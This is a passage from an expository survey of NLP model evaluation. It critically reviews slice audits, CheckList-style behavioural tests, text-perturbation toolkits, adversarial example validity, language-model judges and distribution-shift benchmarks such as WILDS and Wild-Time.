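They compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The usual overall measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The 7B versions of Llama and OLMo had almost the same perplexity, 9.86 and 9.80, yet comparisons between the two families produced the most distinguishing features. Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and runs of tabs, and OLMo was better at some other separators and at HTML in reference sections. The chat version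 of Llama 7B had a much worse perplexity (13.9) than the base version but did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them.

Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether some of these features showed up in what the 13-billion-parameter models wrote. They sampled 500 freely written texts from each model and tested whether eight strings, such as tabs and commas, were more frequent in the texts of the model that predicted them better. Six of the eight differences were significant at the 5% level, but the paper mentions no correction for multiple tests. If applied to the published p-values, Benjamini–Hochberg would keep all six, while Bonferroni would keep only those for tabs, "https" and commas. The result holds up fairly well, but it covers only eight hand-picked strings, and many of the other features are too abstract to count in this way.

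### Decoys for a long list of explanations

An auditor who considers dozens of explanations will tend to pick out those whose effects look larger than they are by chance. Repantis and colleagues propose a procedure, JANUS, to guard against this. The auditor first fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, they calculate the difference between the error rates of examples with and without it.

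To see what chance alone can do, JANUS makes decoys. It takes a real property and shuffles its yes/no values among the discovery examples, so the group sizes stay the same but any link with the errors disappears. If L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) the numbers of real properties and decoys with a difference of at least τ, the estimated share of false findings at that threshold is

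$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

Suppose there are 10 real properties and 200 decoys, and 4 decoys reach the threshold. That is 2% of the decoys, so about 0.2 of the 10 real properties should reach it by chance. If six real properties reach it, the estimated share of false findings is 0.2/6, or about 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at 10% or less. It then reports a property only if the difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

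On the 160 lookup questions, JANUS confirmed six of ten properties, including the five related to long chains. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of their tables. JANUS confirmed no properties on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, while SliceLine found groups with error rates of 55–57% and 85–93%. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 candidate properties had differences of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one had a larger difference than 95% of the decoys, and that difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set.

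The decoys seem to add little. Ordinary permutation tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% level, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six properties and none on the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits in which no property was really linked to the errors. In the LongBench configuration, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of these audits, and Benjamini–Hochberg did so in 1.4%. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced the JANUS rate to about 3.7%.

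They also measured how often JANUS misses a real pattern, which few slice studies do. With samples as small as theirs, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 10 points less than 4% of the time. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the difference was 36–37 points in two configurations and 46–47 points in the third. An audit of 150 questions that confirms no pattern is therefore almost no evidence that the model is equally good at everything. The holdout check and the simulation of missed patterns are the parts most worth copying, and neither depends on decoys.

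### Choosing what to retest after a change

Rerunning old slices on every new version of a model takes a lot of computation when each item is a long task. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) try to use a few items from each slice to predict whether the model has got worse on it. They tested the method on an agent that repairs software by running commands in a loop, using the 500 tasks of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

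CASPER runs the old version on every task and extracts ten signals from the logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing. An evolutionary search then divides the tasks into 52 to 60 slices of 5 to 19 tasks each. It favours slices whose tasks have similar signals and the same outcome, so most slices are almost all successes or almost all failures. After a change, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by how likely it is that performance on them has dropped.

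Muse and colleagues studied two model changes and two prompt changes. One prompt change raised the success rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, yet 12 of the 60 slices got worse, which the overall score would not have shown. To measure how well CASPER ranked the slices, they plotted the share of worsened slices found against the share of slices inspected and calculated the area under the curve. CASPER's area was 7.7% to 49.5% larger than that of a random order.

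The comparison favours CASPER. Its ranking requires first running four tasks per slice, or 208 to 240 of the 500 tasks, while the random order uses none of those results. In a slice of five, those four tasks nearly determine the slice's final score because they count towards it. A fairer baseline would rank the slices by the failures seen in those same runs.

Muse and colleagues also count a slice as worse if its failure rate rises at all. In a slice of five tasks, one extra failure raises that rate by 20 percentage points. CASPER's method of choosing slices makes a chance increase more likely, because a slice in which the old version succeeded on every task can only stay level or get worse. The researchers set the model's randomness to its minimum, which reduces this noise but may not remove it. Running the unchanged agent twice and counting the slices that "got worse" would show how much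 remains.

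## How can an input be changed while the right answer stays known?

Items that a tester selects from a dataset already have labels from its annotators. When the tester edits an item, no annotator has labelled the new version, so the tester has to assume that the old label still fits or that the edit changed the right answer in a predictable way. If that assumption is wrong, the test can penalise a model for answering correctly.

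### One sentence, three tests

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method and Python tool for planning and writing tests. They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where testers often judge a program by its inputs and outputs without looking at the code. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names, the order of events, or who did what to whom, and whose columns are three types of test.

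A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. The tester can write many at once from a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" by listing words for each slot. Two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service") give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all negative. RoBERTa can suggest more words for a slot, and the tester throws out the unsuitable ones.

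An invariance test uses an edit that should not change the model's answer, while a directional expectation test uses one that should move the answer in a known direction. Neither needs labels for the original inputs, so Ribeiro and colleagues could use unlabelled tweets to airlines.

A sentence from the template, with a place name added, can go through all three types. Suppose a model gives the probability that a text is positive, and answers "positive" if this is above 0.5:

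| Type of test | Input | Requirement | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food in Denver." | the answer is "negative" | 0.62 | fail |
| Invariance | "Dallas" in place of "Denver" | the answer stays the same | 0.62 → 0.58 | pass |
| Directional expectation | "You are lame." added at the end | the text does not become more positive | 0.62 → 0.55 | pass |

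The model gets the sentence wrong but still passes two of the tests, because they compare its answers with each other rather than with the correct answer. A model that labeled every text neutral would pass every invariance test. CheckList's published invariance tests also counted a failure only if the model's answer changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

The score is the failure rate, the share of the tester's cases that the model fails. Sentences from one template are not independent, so the confidence interval from the previous section would be much too narrow for a claim about negation in general.

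### Sentiment services in 2019

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results the following April. For comparison, they also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Some of the failure rates, in per cent, were:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
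| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Neutral words between the negation and the praise | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Place name changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Insult added to a tweet | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

Google's service also failed 76.4% of the cases from the "I didn't love the food" template. These are old systems, and Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, so the table doesn't show typical performance even for 2019. Some of the required answers are also debatable. For example, the required label for "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" is negative, although neutral seems defensible.

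The results for the two research models are more informative, because both had done well on a selected slice. About 18% of the SST-2 validation examples contain a negation, and on those BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. Yet BERT failed on most of the template sentences with the negation at the end. The template removes other clues to the verdict that negated film reviews often contain.

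A low failure rate can be misleading too. Ribeiro and colleagues tested RoBERTa on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. It never failed on non-duplicates such as "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?", but it failed on 88.6% of pairs with the same meaning, as with "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A model that answered "not duplicates" whenever it saw a "not" would fail 0% of the first set and 100% of the second, so RoBERTa's perfect score on the first set is no evidence that it understood the negation.

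Templates also make it easy to run the comparison missing from Robustness Gym's pronoun example. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT question-answering model on texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", asking who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the man and the woman, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The sentences were otherwise the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

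### Does the grid help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the three services. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own test sets for negation and emojis. It came up with about 30 new tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20 of them. The team found many faults it hadn't known about and said it would adopt the method. Like the Salesforce session, this one is weak evidence of how well a team would manage without the tool's creators.

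A second study was better controlled. Eighteen people with some experience in language processing had two hours to test BERT on QQP. One group of six had no guidance, another had CheckList's list of abilities, and the last had the list and the template tools. The averages per person were:

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
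| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of examples by forty but added less than one fault per person, a difference too small to trust with groups of six. The participants rated the severity of the faults themselves, but another person later rated them and reached nearly the same totals. The study suggests that even a plain list of things to consider is a good starting point for choosing tests.

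### Ready-made edits

CheckList includes some general edits, such as typos and name changes, but testers have to write most of the rest. TextFlint and NL-Augmenter supply much larger collections.

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolkit for English and Chinese with 20 general transformations and 60 task-specific ones. Like Robustness Gym, the toolkit selects subpopulations and runs attacks. The general transformations include typing errors, contractions and the errors software makes when reading scanned text ("l1ke" for "like"). A user can chain several transformations, for instance by inserting an adverb and then swapping a name.

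Whether an edit keeps the right answer depends on the task. TextFlint can turn "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new sentence makes little sense, but the part-of-speech labels stay correct because the new word is still a noun. Similarly, adding "doesn't" to "John lives in Ireland" is harmless in a test of grammatical analysis, but it reverses the meaning and so would invalidate the answer in a test of inference. For reviews that rate several things, TextFlint can change "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", which reverses the opinion of the burgers without changing the opinion of the fries.

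Gui and colleagues sometimes overestimate how widely an edit applies. They regard inserting an adverb as suitable for most tasks. In NLI, though, a premise may support "A man is running" without supporting "A man is happily running". They had people rate the plausibility and grammaticality of every transformation, but a plausible, grammatical sentence can still have the wrong label.

They ran more than 67,000 evaluations of 95 models and systems on 6,903 transformed datasets. Almost every model did markedly worse, and BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on some tasks, including NLI. They conclude that most of the models are "almost unusable in real scenarios". The results can't support that conclusion, because they don't measure how often users would write such inputs.

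*NL-Augmenter* grew out of the work on GEM by Mille and colleagues. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) built it by inviting other researchers to contribute edits as Python code in return for co-authorship. They collected 117 transformations and 23 filters that select subpopulations by properties such as length or toxicity. Contributors had to supply test cases and list the tasks and languages that their code supports. The collection is more varied than TextFlint's, with edits for Indian-language keyboards, Spanish grammatical gender and the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. It also includes looser paraphrases that only approximately keep the meaning, so users have to check more for themselves.

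One of its edits replaces nouns with broader or narrower terms. Take the premise "A dog is asleep on the sofa" and the hypothesis "A dog is asleep". Changing "dog" to "animal" in the hypothesis keeps the entailment, but the same change in the premise breaks it, because the animal might be a cat. Because the effect depends on which sentence is edited, the contributor of an edit cannot say in general whether it preserves the right answer, even for a single task.

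Dhole and colleagues tested four models with part of the collection: two RoBERTa sentiment classifiers, a BERT model for QQP and a larger RoBERTa model for MNLI, an NLI dataset with text from many genres. They edited a random 20% of each validation set, changing only the first question in QQP pairs and only the premise in MNLI pairs. Replacing letters with similar-looking ones lowered accuracy from 94% to 56% on SST-2, from 92% to 69% on QQP and from 91% to 47% on MNLI.

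Their averages for whole classes of edits are less reliable. They report that character-level edits lowered the MNLI model's score by over 31 points on average, compared with 4.4 for vocabulary changes, but the first figure comes from only one transformation and the second from 30. Another entry shows a 94-point drop on SST-2 for a transformation that changed 0% of the sentences, which must be an error in the run or the table.

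Surprisingly, edits tagged as always preserving meaning lowered the four models' scores by an average of 7.4 to 11.2 points, compared with 1.5 to 5.5 points for edits tagged as possibly changing it. People had assigned many of the tags by hand, and Dhole and colleagues suspect that the tags were inconsistent. But the difference may be partly real. Replacing letters with look-alikes leaves the meaning intact for a human reader but produces strings that are rare in the model's training data, whereas a loose paraphrase consists of ordinary words.

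### The average edit and the worst one

An attack, by contrast, uses edits chosen to target one model. TextAttack, the best-known library of attacks, builds each attack from four parts. The goal defines success, such as making the model classify a negative review as positive. The transformation generates possible edits, for example by replacing words with synonyms, and the constraints rule out edits that change the original too much. The search method determines which of the remaining edits to try next. TextFlint builds its 16 attacks on TextAttack.

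Transformations and attacks measure different kinds of robustness. Let T(x) be the set of allowed edits of an input x, all of which keep its right answer y. For n inputs and a model f, average-case and worst-case accuracy are

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|T(x_i)|}\sum_{x' \in T(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x' \in T(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

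The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Suppose there are 100 questions with 20 allowed edits each. The model answers every edited version of 60 questions correctly, and for each of the other 40 it fails on exactly one edit. It fails on 40 of 2,000 edited questions, so its average-case accuracy is 98%. But an opponent who can try all the edits can make the model fail on 40 of the 100 original questions, so the model's worst-case accuracy is 60%.

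Average-case accuracy is more relevant to customers who make typing errors, provided the tester's edits resemble their errors. Worst-case accuracy matters for the spam filter. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the set of allowed edits grows, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without a description of that set. An attack also usually tries only some of the allowed edits, so it may miss one that works, and the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the attack suggests. Dhole and colleagues presented NL-Augmenter as a tool for the average case and planned to add support for the worst case.

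### Edits that should change the answer

A model that ignores part of its input will do well on any test in which that part doesn't matter. To catch it, the tester needs small edits that change the right answer, like the "not biased" question. Ribeiro and colleagues automated some of these by changing a name or place in only one of two duplicate questions, but people can make subtler edits by hand.

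Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define a contrast set as a sample of inputs within a small distance ε of an original, each with its own right answer. The original can be one of them. For text, the experts who write the set have to judge what counts as a small change. A contrast set might consist of this pair:

- "The seats were cramped, but I would fly with them again." (positive)
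- "The seats were cramped, and I would not fly with them again." (negative)

Gardner and colleagues call a model consistent on a set if it gets every member right. A model that treats "cramped" as a sign of a bad review answers "negative" to both reviews in the pair. On 100 pairs like this one, its accuracy would be 50% and its consistency 0%. Random guessing would also average 50% accuracy, but its consistency would average 25%. Consistency therefore distinguishes a model that has learned the wrong rule from one that is guessing, even though their accuracy is the same.

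Consistency also depends on set size. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be consistent on 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five. Consistency scores are comparable only if the sets are of similar size.

Kaushik and colleagues used a related method in 2019 to make counterfactually revised data. They asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews and NLI pairs to fit a different label, with as few changes as possible, and used the revisions for both training and testing. If "cramped" appears in both a review and its revision, which have opposite labels, a model cannot use the word to tell them apart. Dhole and colleagues accept that hand-written edits may be of higher quality than automatic ones, but someone has to do the work of writing them afresh for each task.

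### How often is the label wrong?

Edits that accidentally change the right answer distort test results out of proportion to their number. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits do so and the tester keeps the old labels. A perfect model would score 95%, and a model that missed those 50 changes could score higher. A fairly good model might get 40 of the 950 valid items wrong and give the new, correct answer on 40 of the other 50. It would be marked wrong 80 times, and half of those failures would come from the 5% of edits that are faulty.

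An attack makes this worse because it searches for apparent failures, and changing the right answer is an easy way to produce one. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) checked the output of eight automatic attacks on tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language benchmarks. They generated each example by attacking BERT, RoBERTa or a combination of RoBERTa models, and discarded it if it did not also fool the other two. They then removed examples that changed too many words or were too unlike the original. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example, which was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label.

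The abstract of the paper describes about 90% of the examples as invalid, because they change the meaning or mislead human annotators. That greatly overstates what the annotators found. For successful word-level attacks on SST-2, the average losses at each stage were:

| Reason for removal | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Did not fool the other models | 61.5% |
| Too many changed words | 16.0% |
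| Fewer than four of five annotators agreed | 8.1% |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9% |
| Kept | 10.4% |

An example that fools only one model may be valid, so the first row doesn't show whether the labels are correct. The annotators saw only the examples that passed the automatic filters, about 22.4%, and rejected just over half of those. By the same calculation, they rejected 58% to 71% for the other four tasks.

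Even these figures are hard to apply to attacks in general. Requiring an example to fool all three models favours faulty examples, because a good model will be marked wrong whenever the edit has really changed the right answer. Some rejections may also have had nothing to do with the edits, since the annotators' majority vote matched the official label for 85 of 100 unedited MNLI examples. Putting unedited examples through the same filter would have shown how many rejections were due to the edits.

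Whether an edit preserves the right answer depends heavily on the type of edit. On SST-2, annotators rejected about 22% of the examples they saw from TextBugger, which introduces typing errors and look-alike characters. They rejected 63% from TextFooler, which substitutes words with similar embeddings, and 65% from SememePSO, which takes substitutes from a knowledge base. Readers can usually correct a misspelt word, but they tend to take a wrong word at face value. Sometimes they do look past a wrong word. In one example that passed the checks, a question about which people "influenced" someone's life the most had that word changed to "infected", and it was still labelled a duplicate of a question about influence.

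Wang and colleagues combined the surviving examples with hand-written and rule-based ones to make AdvGLUE, a robustness benchmark. BERT averaged 33.7 on it, compared with 85.8 on GLUE. Much of that drop was inevitable because the filter kept examples that had already caused errors in BERT and RoBERTa models. The scores of models not used in the selection are better evidence. ELECTRA's score fell from 93.2 to 41.7 and DeBERTa's from 92.7 to 60.9, so the examples exposed faults that several models shared.

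### Using a language model as the judge

Paying five people to check every edit is expensive, and researchers now often ask a language model instead. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) does this for a new IBM library of 68 edits in 11 families. The library makes one edit per call, and most of its edits give the same result when the settings are the same. Researchers can therefore use it to ensure that two studies reporting a score for "typos" made the same typos. The library can also run the edits from Brittlebench, a study of prompted language models.

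Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether 313 edited texts had the same meaning as their originals. The model accepted 100% of formatting edits, such as extra spaces and line breaks, and 74% of word-level edits, which include typing errors, synonyms and missing stop words. To check that the model wasn't simply approving everything, Tran included edits meant to change the content, such as added hidden instructions. It accepted only 15% of those.

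The percentages are less precise than they look because all the pairs come from six hand-picked texts. With six formatting edits, there are at most 36 pairs. Even if these were independent, 36 successes out of 36 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 8%. Tran describes the scores as a demonstration that the check works, not a validated ranking of the edits.

Tran also gives early results from a larger study of multiple-choice science questions. One edit replaces words with others that people often confuse, such as "their" with "there". It left each model's average accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty answers per model, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. McNemar's test would not show a significant difference, since these changes balance out. Random word choice can't explain the changes either, because the models ranked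 fixed answers. Tran doesn't give the number of questions, so we can't tell what share of the answers changed.

A judge is useful for removing edits that have clearly gone wrong, but it cannot certify that the right answer is unchanged, for several reasons. The simplest is that an edit can change the meaning of an input without changing the answer. The judge gave low marks to edits that put an emotional plea before a question, although a plea doesn't change the answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" It would presumably also reject TextFlint's "imponderable", although the part-of-speech label is still correct. An edit can also look like a harmless paraphrase and still change the answer, as replacing "at least three" with "more than three" may do in an arithmetic problem. A better prompt would show the judge the task and the original answer, then ask whether that answer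 is still correct.

A judge may also share the weaknesses of the models under test. Yoon and colleagues found that language models often give the same answer to a question after someone negates it, and a judge with that fault could approve an edit that inserts "not". A judge could also reject an edit that preserves the meaning but uses look-alike letters or invisible characters. The judge gave low scores to perturber's character-level edits, which Tran says a reader can still understand. Those scores may reflect the judge's trouble with unusual characters more than any change of meaning.

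One of Tran's published examples is hard to defend. An edit that restructures questions changed "What is the capital of France" to a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the meaning as unchanged. The table cuts off the rest of the new question, but it is difficult to think of an ending that would make "Paris" the right answer.

Tran's evaluation has no human ratings to show how common such mistakes are. To measure that, people would need to answer a random sample of edited questions from each family of edits without seeing the originals. The sample would need to include edits the judge accepted and edits it rejected. Checking only the items that a model got wrong would bias the estimate, because bad labels are concentrated there.

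## How is a model tested on data that differ from its training data?

A transformation such as adding a typing error changes one known thing about an input, but users' texts can differ from the training data in topic, style, date and author at once, and no simple rule reproduces all of those differences. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates natural shifts, which arise when people use a model on different data, from synthetic ones, which researchers create to challenge it. Edited inputs, attacks and contrast sets count as synthetic. To study a natural shift, testers need real text of a different kind from the training data, with correct labels.

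### What can change

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. For example, a sentiment model's training data of film reviews may not have contained "The motor died after a week", but the correct label for that sentence is still negative. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes large language models as fairly resilient to mild covariate shifts, because they were trained on so much text, but liable to fail abruptly on another language or on specialised jargon.

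In a label shift, some labels become more common while the texts with each label stay the same. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 80% of spam and 95% of ordinary messages. If 10% of messages are spam, its accuracy is 93.5%. If the share of spam rises to 50%, the same filter's accuracy falls to 87.5%.

Concept drift is a change in the correct label for the same input, as when an insult becomes slang for something good. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, give the example of "neural network attack" in the title of a scientific paper. The phrase used to indicate a paper on computer security, but machine-learning researchers gradually adopted it.

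Real shifts are usually mixtures of these. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, such as authors or sources:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

Here P_d is the distribution of texts and labels in domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the data. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, but the shares differ. For example, inputs with negation may make up 5% of the training data and 28% of the test data. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from the training data.

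### Making a shifted test set

The easiest method is to split an existing dataset by an attribute its makers recorded, such as year, author or domain. The tester can train the model on earlier years and test it on later ones, or hold out all the texts by certain authors for testing. With ten domains, the tester can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each domain has been the test set once.

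Testers can also hold out a combination of features that appear only separately in the training data. For example, a model might be trained on restaurant reviews with negation and hotel reviews without it, then tested on hotel reviews with negation. If it does well on the two kinds of review it was trained on but badly on the new kind, it has probably learned to handle negation only in restaurant reviews.

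Researchers can also train a model on one public dataset and test it on others for the same task. BOSS, a suite from 2023, does this for five tasks, with one training dataset and three shifted test sets each, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). But two datasets differ in more than their text. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that even human scores differ by 10 points between two popular question-answering datasets, SQuAD and NewsQA.

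Miller and colleagues avoided most of this problem by collecting new data. In SQuAD, a model reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and marks the words that answer a question. They repeated the original procedure, with the same instructions for crowd workers, on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the new test sets. They scored the models by F1, which measures how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of a correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon.

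Models may score lower on new text because it is harder. To check, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, and their scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. They also checked whether the new sets had more of the answer types that models find difficult. For example, a model that scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places would average 87.5 on an even mixture but 82.5 on a set with 70% places, even though it is no worse at either type. Reweighting the scores to account for the mix of answer types explained only a small part of the models' drops.

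Few studies have such a human comparison, and without one the choice of baseline matters greatly. If a model trained on news scores 90% on news and 80% on forum posts, it loses ten points. But if a model trained on the same amount of forum text scores only 82% on those posts, eight of the ten points come from the difficulty of the posts and two from the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the two models on the same test data. They rarely had enough text to train the second model only on the new domain, so where possible they trained it on a mixture of old and new.

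### Worst groups and later years

Most of the ten datasets in WILDS consist of images, but three consist of text or code. In one, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not. Koh and colleagues form 16 overlapping groups, each containing either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. They report the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. In another, a model predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They test it on reviewers who are not in the training data and report the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. For Python code, they test how accurately a model completes the names of methods and classes in projects that are not in the training data.

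*Wild-Time* divides its data by date. In one of its text tasks, a model learns to assign HuffPost headlines to news categories using headlines from the years up to 2015, and is tested on later ones. In another, a model predicts the subject category of an arXiv preprint from its title.

| Task | Ordinary score | Score under shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 92.2 (all comments) | 56.0 (worst group) | Koh and colleagues |
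| Star ratings | 71.9 (average) | 53.8 (tenth-percentile reviewer) | Koh and colleagues |
| Code completion | 75.4 (familiar projects) | 67.9 (new projects) | Koh and colleagues |
| Headline categories | 79.4 (earlier years) | 70.4 (later years) | Yao and colleagues |
| Paper categories | 53.8 (earlier years) | 45.9 (later years) | Yao and colleagues |

These results are dated, since the models for comments, reviews, headlines and titles were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. The table still shows what each design measures.

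All the comments in a group have the same correct label, so random guessing between the two labels would score 50%, and 56.0% is only slightly better. But some of the gap between this score and the average may be unrelated to identity. If toxic comments are rare, a model can miss many of them in every group and still have a high average. To check this, a tester would also need the detection rate for toxic comments that mention no identity.

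The tenth-percentile score depends partly on chance, as does the score on the worst slice in a long report. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer, and each had written 75 reviews, chance alone would put the tenth percentile at about 65%.

Both benchmarks also exaggerate how often a shift harms performance, because their makers included only datasets with a substantial drop. Koh and colleagues list some they left out, including Amazon reviews divided by product category or date and Yelp reviews divided by user or date. The *Wild-Time* abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the published scores for its single split by date imply about 15% across all six tasks.

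Most special training methods did not help, but one that concentrates on the group with the highest loss raised the worst-group score on comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. Training on data in order of date, so that the latest years influence the model most, can also help. When Yao and colleagues did this with the paper titles, accuracy on later titles rose from 45.9% to 50.3%. The same procedure made no difference for headlines.

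More recent studies find the same kind of problem. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models predict text less well the further its year is from that of their training text. It argues that old test data should therefore count for less. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tests detectors of machine-written text by training on nine domains and testing on the tenth. In all ten rounds, the basic detector did much worse on the new domain than on familiar ones. Its probabilities gave no warning of this, since 99.4% of its 10,000 predictions on new domains had a probability below 5% or above 95%.

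### Are random splits too generous?

The usual held-out test set is a random sample of the dataset. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argue that testing on such a sample makes models look better than they are. They compared four kinds of test set on seven tasks: random examples, the longest sentences, a cluster of similar examples chosen to be unlike the rest, and new samples from similar sources. They call the cluster an adversarial split, although it isn't chosen by searching for a particular model's errors.

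Because the test sets differ, they report how much of a simple baseline's error the model removes. If the model scores p and the baseline b, this is

$$r = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. Four of the results were:

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Cluster | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
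| Noticing two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |

The random split overestimated performance on all seven tasks. Testing on the longest sentences overestimated it on five, and testing on the clusters did so on four. Rankings also changed. Removing one component from the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but slightly raised it on the new sample, from 0.927 to 0.930.

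Yet the new samples differ somewhat from the old data. The tagger was trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on articles from Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, which were labelled in a separate project. Søgaard and colleagues regard the two sources as the same domain. As evidence, they report that a simple classifier could tell the old data from the new only 69% of the time, compared with 64% for two sections of the old data. Users would expect a news tagger to work on both newspapers and agencies. But a random split of the *Wall Street Journal* data can accurately estimate performance on that newspaper and still be a poor guide to performance on Xinhua.

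The new Wikipedia set collected by Miller and colleagues supports this reading. It came from the same encyclopedia as the original test set, at about the same date and by nearly the same procedure. The average model's F1 differed by only 1.5 points between the two sets, even though developers had compared their models on the original for years. The large drops appeared when the text came from a different source.

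Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets or, failing that, deliberately biased splits. The first suggestion is stronger. Their results give little guidance on which biased split to choose, because testing on the longest sentences was too hard for two tasks and too easy for five.

### When nobody knows what the model has read

Distribution shift is hard to verify for current language models because their developers usually train them on vast amounts of web text without publishing a list of it. Amazon reviews were a new domain for a SQuAD model, but the training data of a model trained on the web may include those same reviews and their ratings. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states the assumption that its two shifted test sets lie outside the models' training data. If that assumption is wrong, a good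 score may reflect familiarity with the test data.

A partial solution is to test a model on text written after its training data ended, since that text cannot be in those data. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has 254 puzzles posted in May and June 2026, after the stated cutoff of six of the nine models it tests, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tests models on newly published text in general. Such test data have to be replaced regularly, because later models may train on them.

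A model's stated training cutoff is a weak guarantee that the model has not seen later texts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that companies publish the cutoff to tell users how current a model's knowledge is, and that the true date may be a few months later. The stated date may also cover only the main training phase, while user ratings collected afterwards add some newer information. A text posted after the cutoff may also be a copy of an older one.

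Even with a reliable date, accuracy may fall after the cutoff because the model memorised older items, because the newer ones are harder, or because the world has changed and the model's knowledge is out of date. *Puzzling-Bench* acknowledges that its recent slice cannot separate exposure from a change in difficulty. The evaluation set includes only 56 of the recent puzzles, so at 50% accuracy the confidence interval is about 13 points either way.

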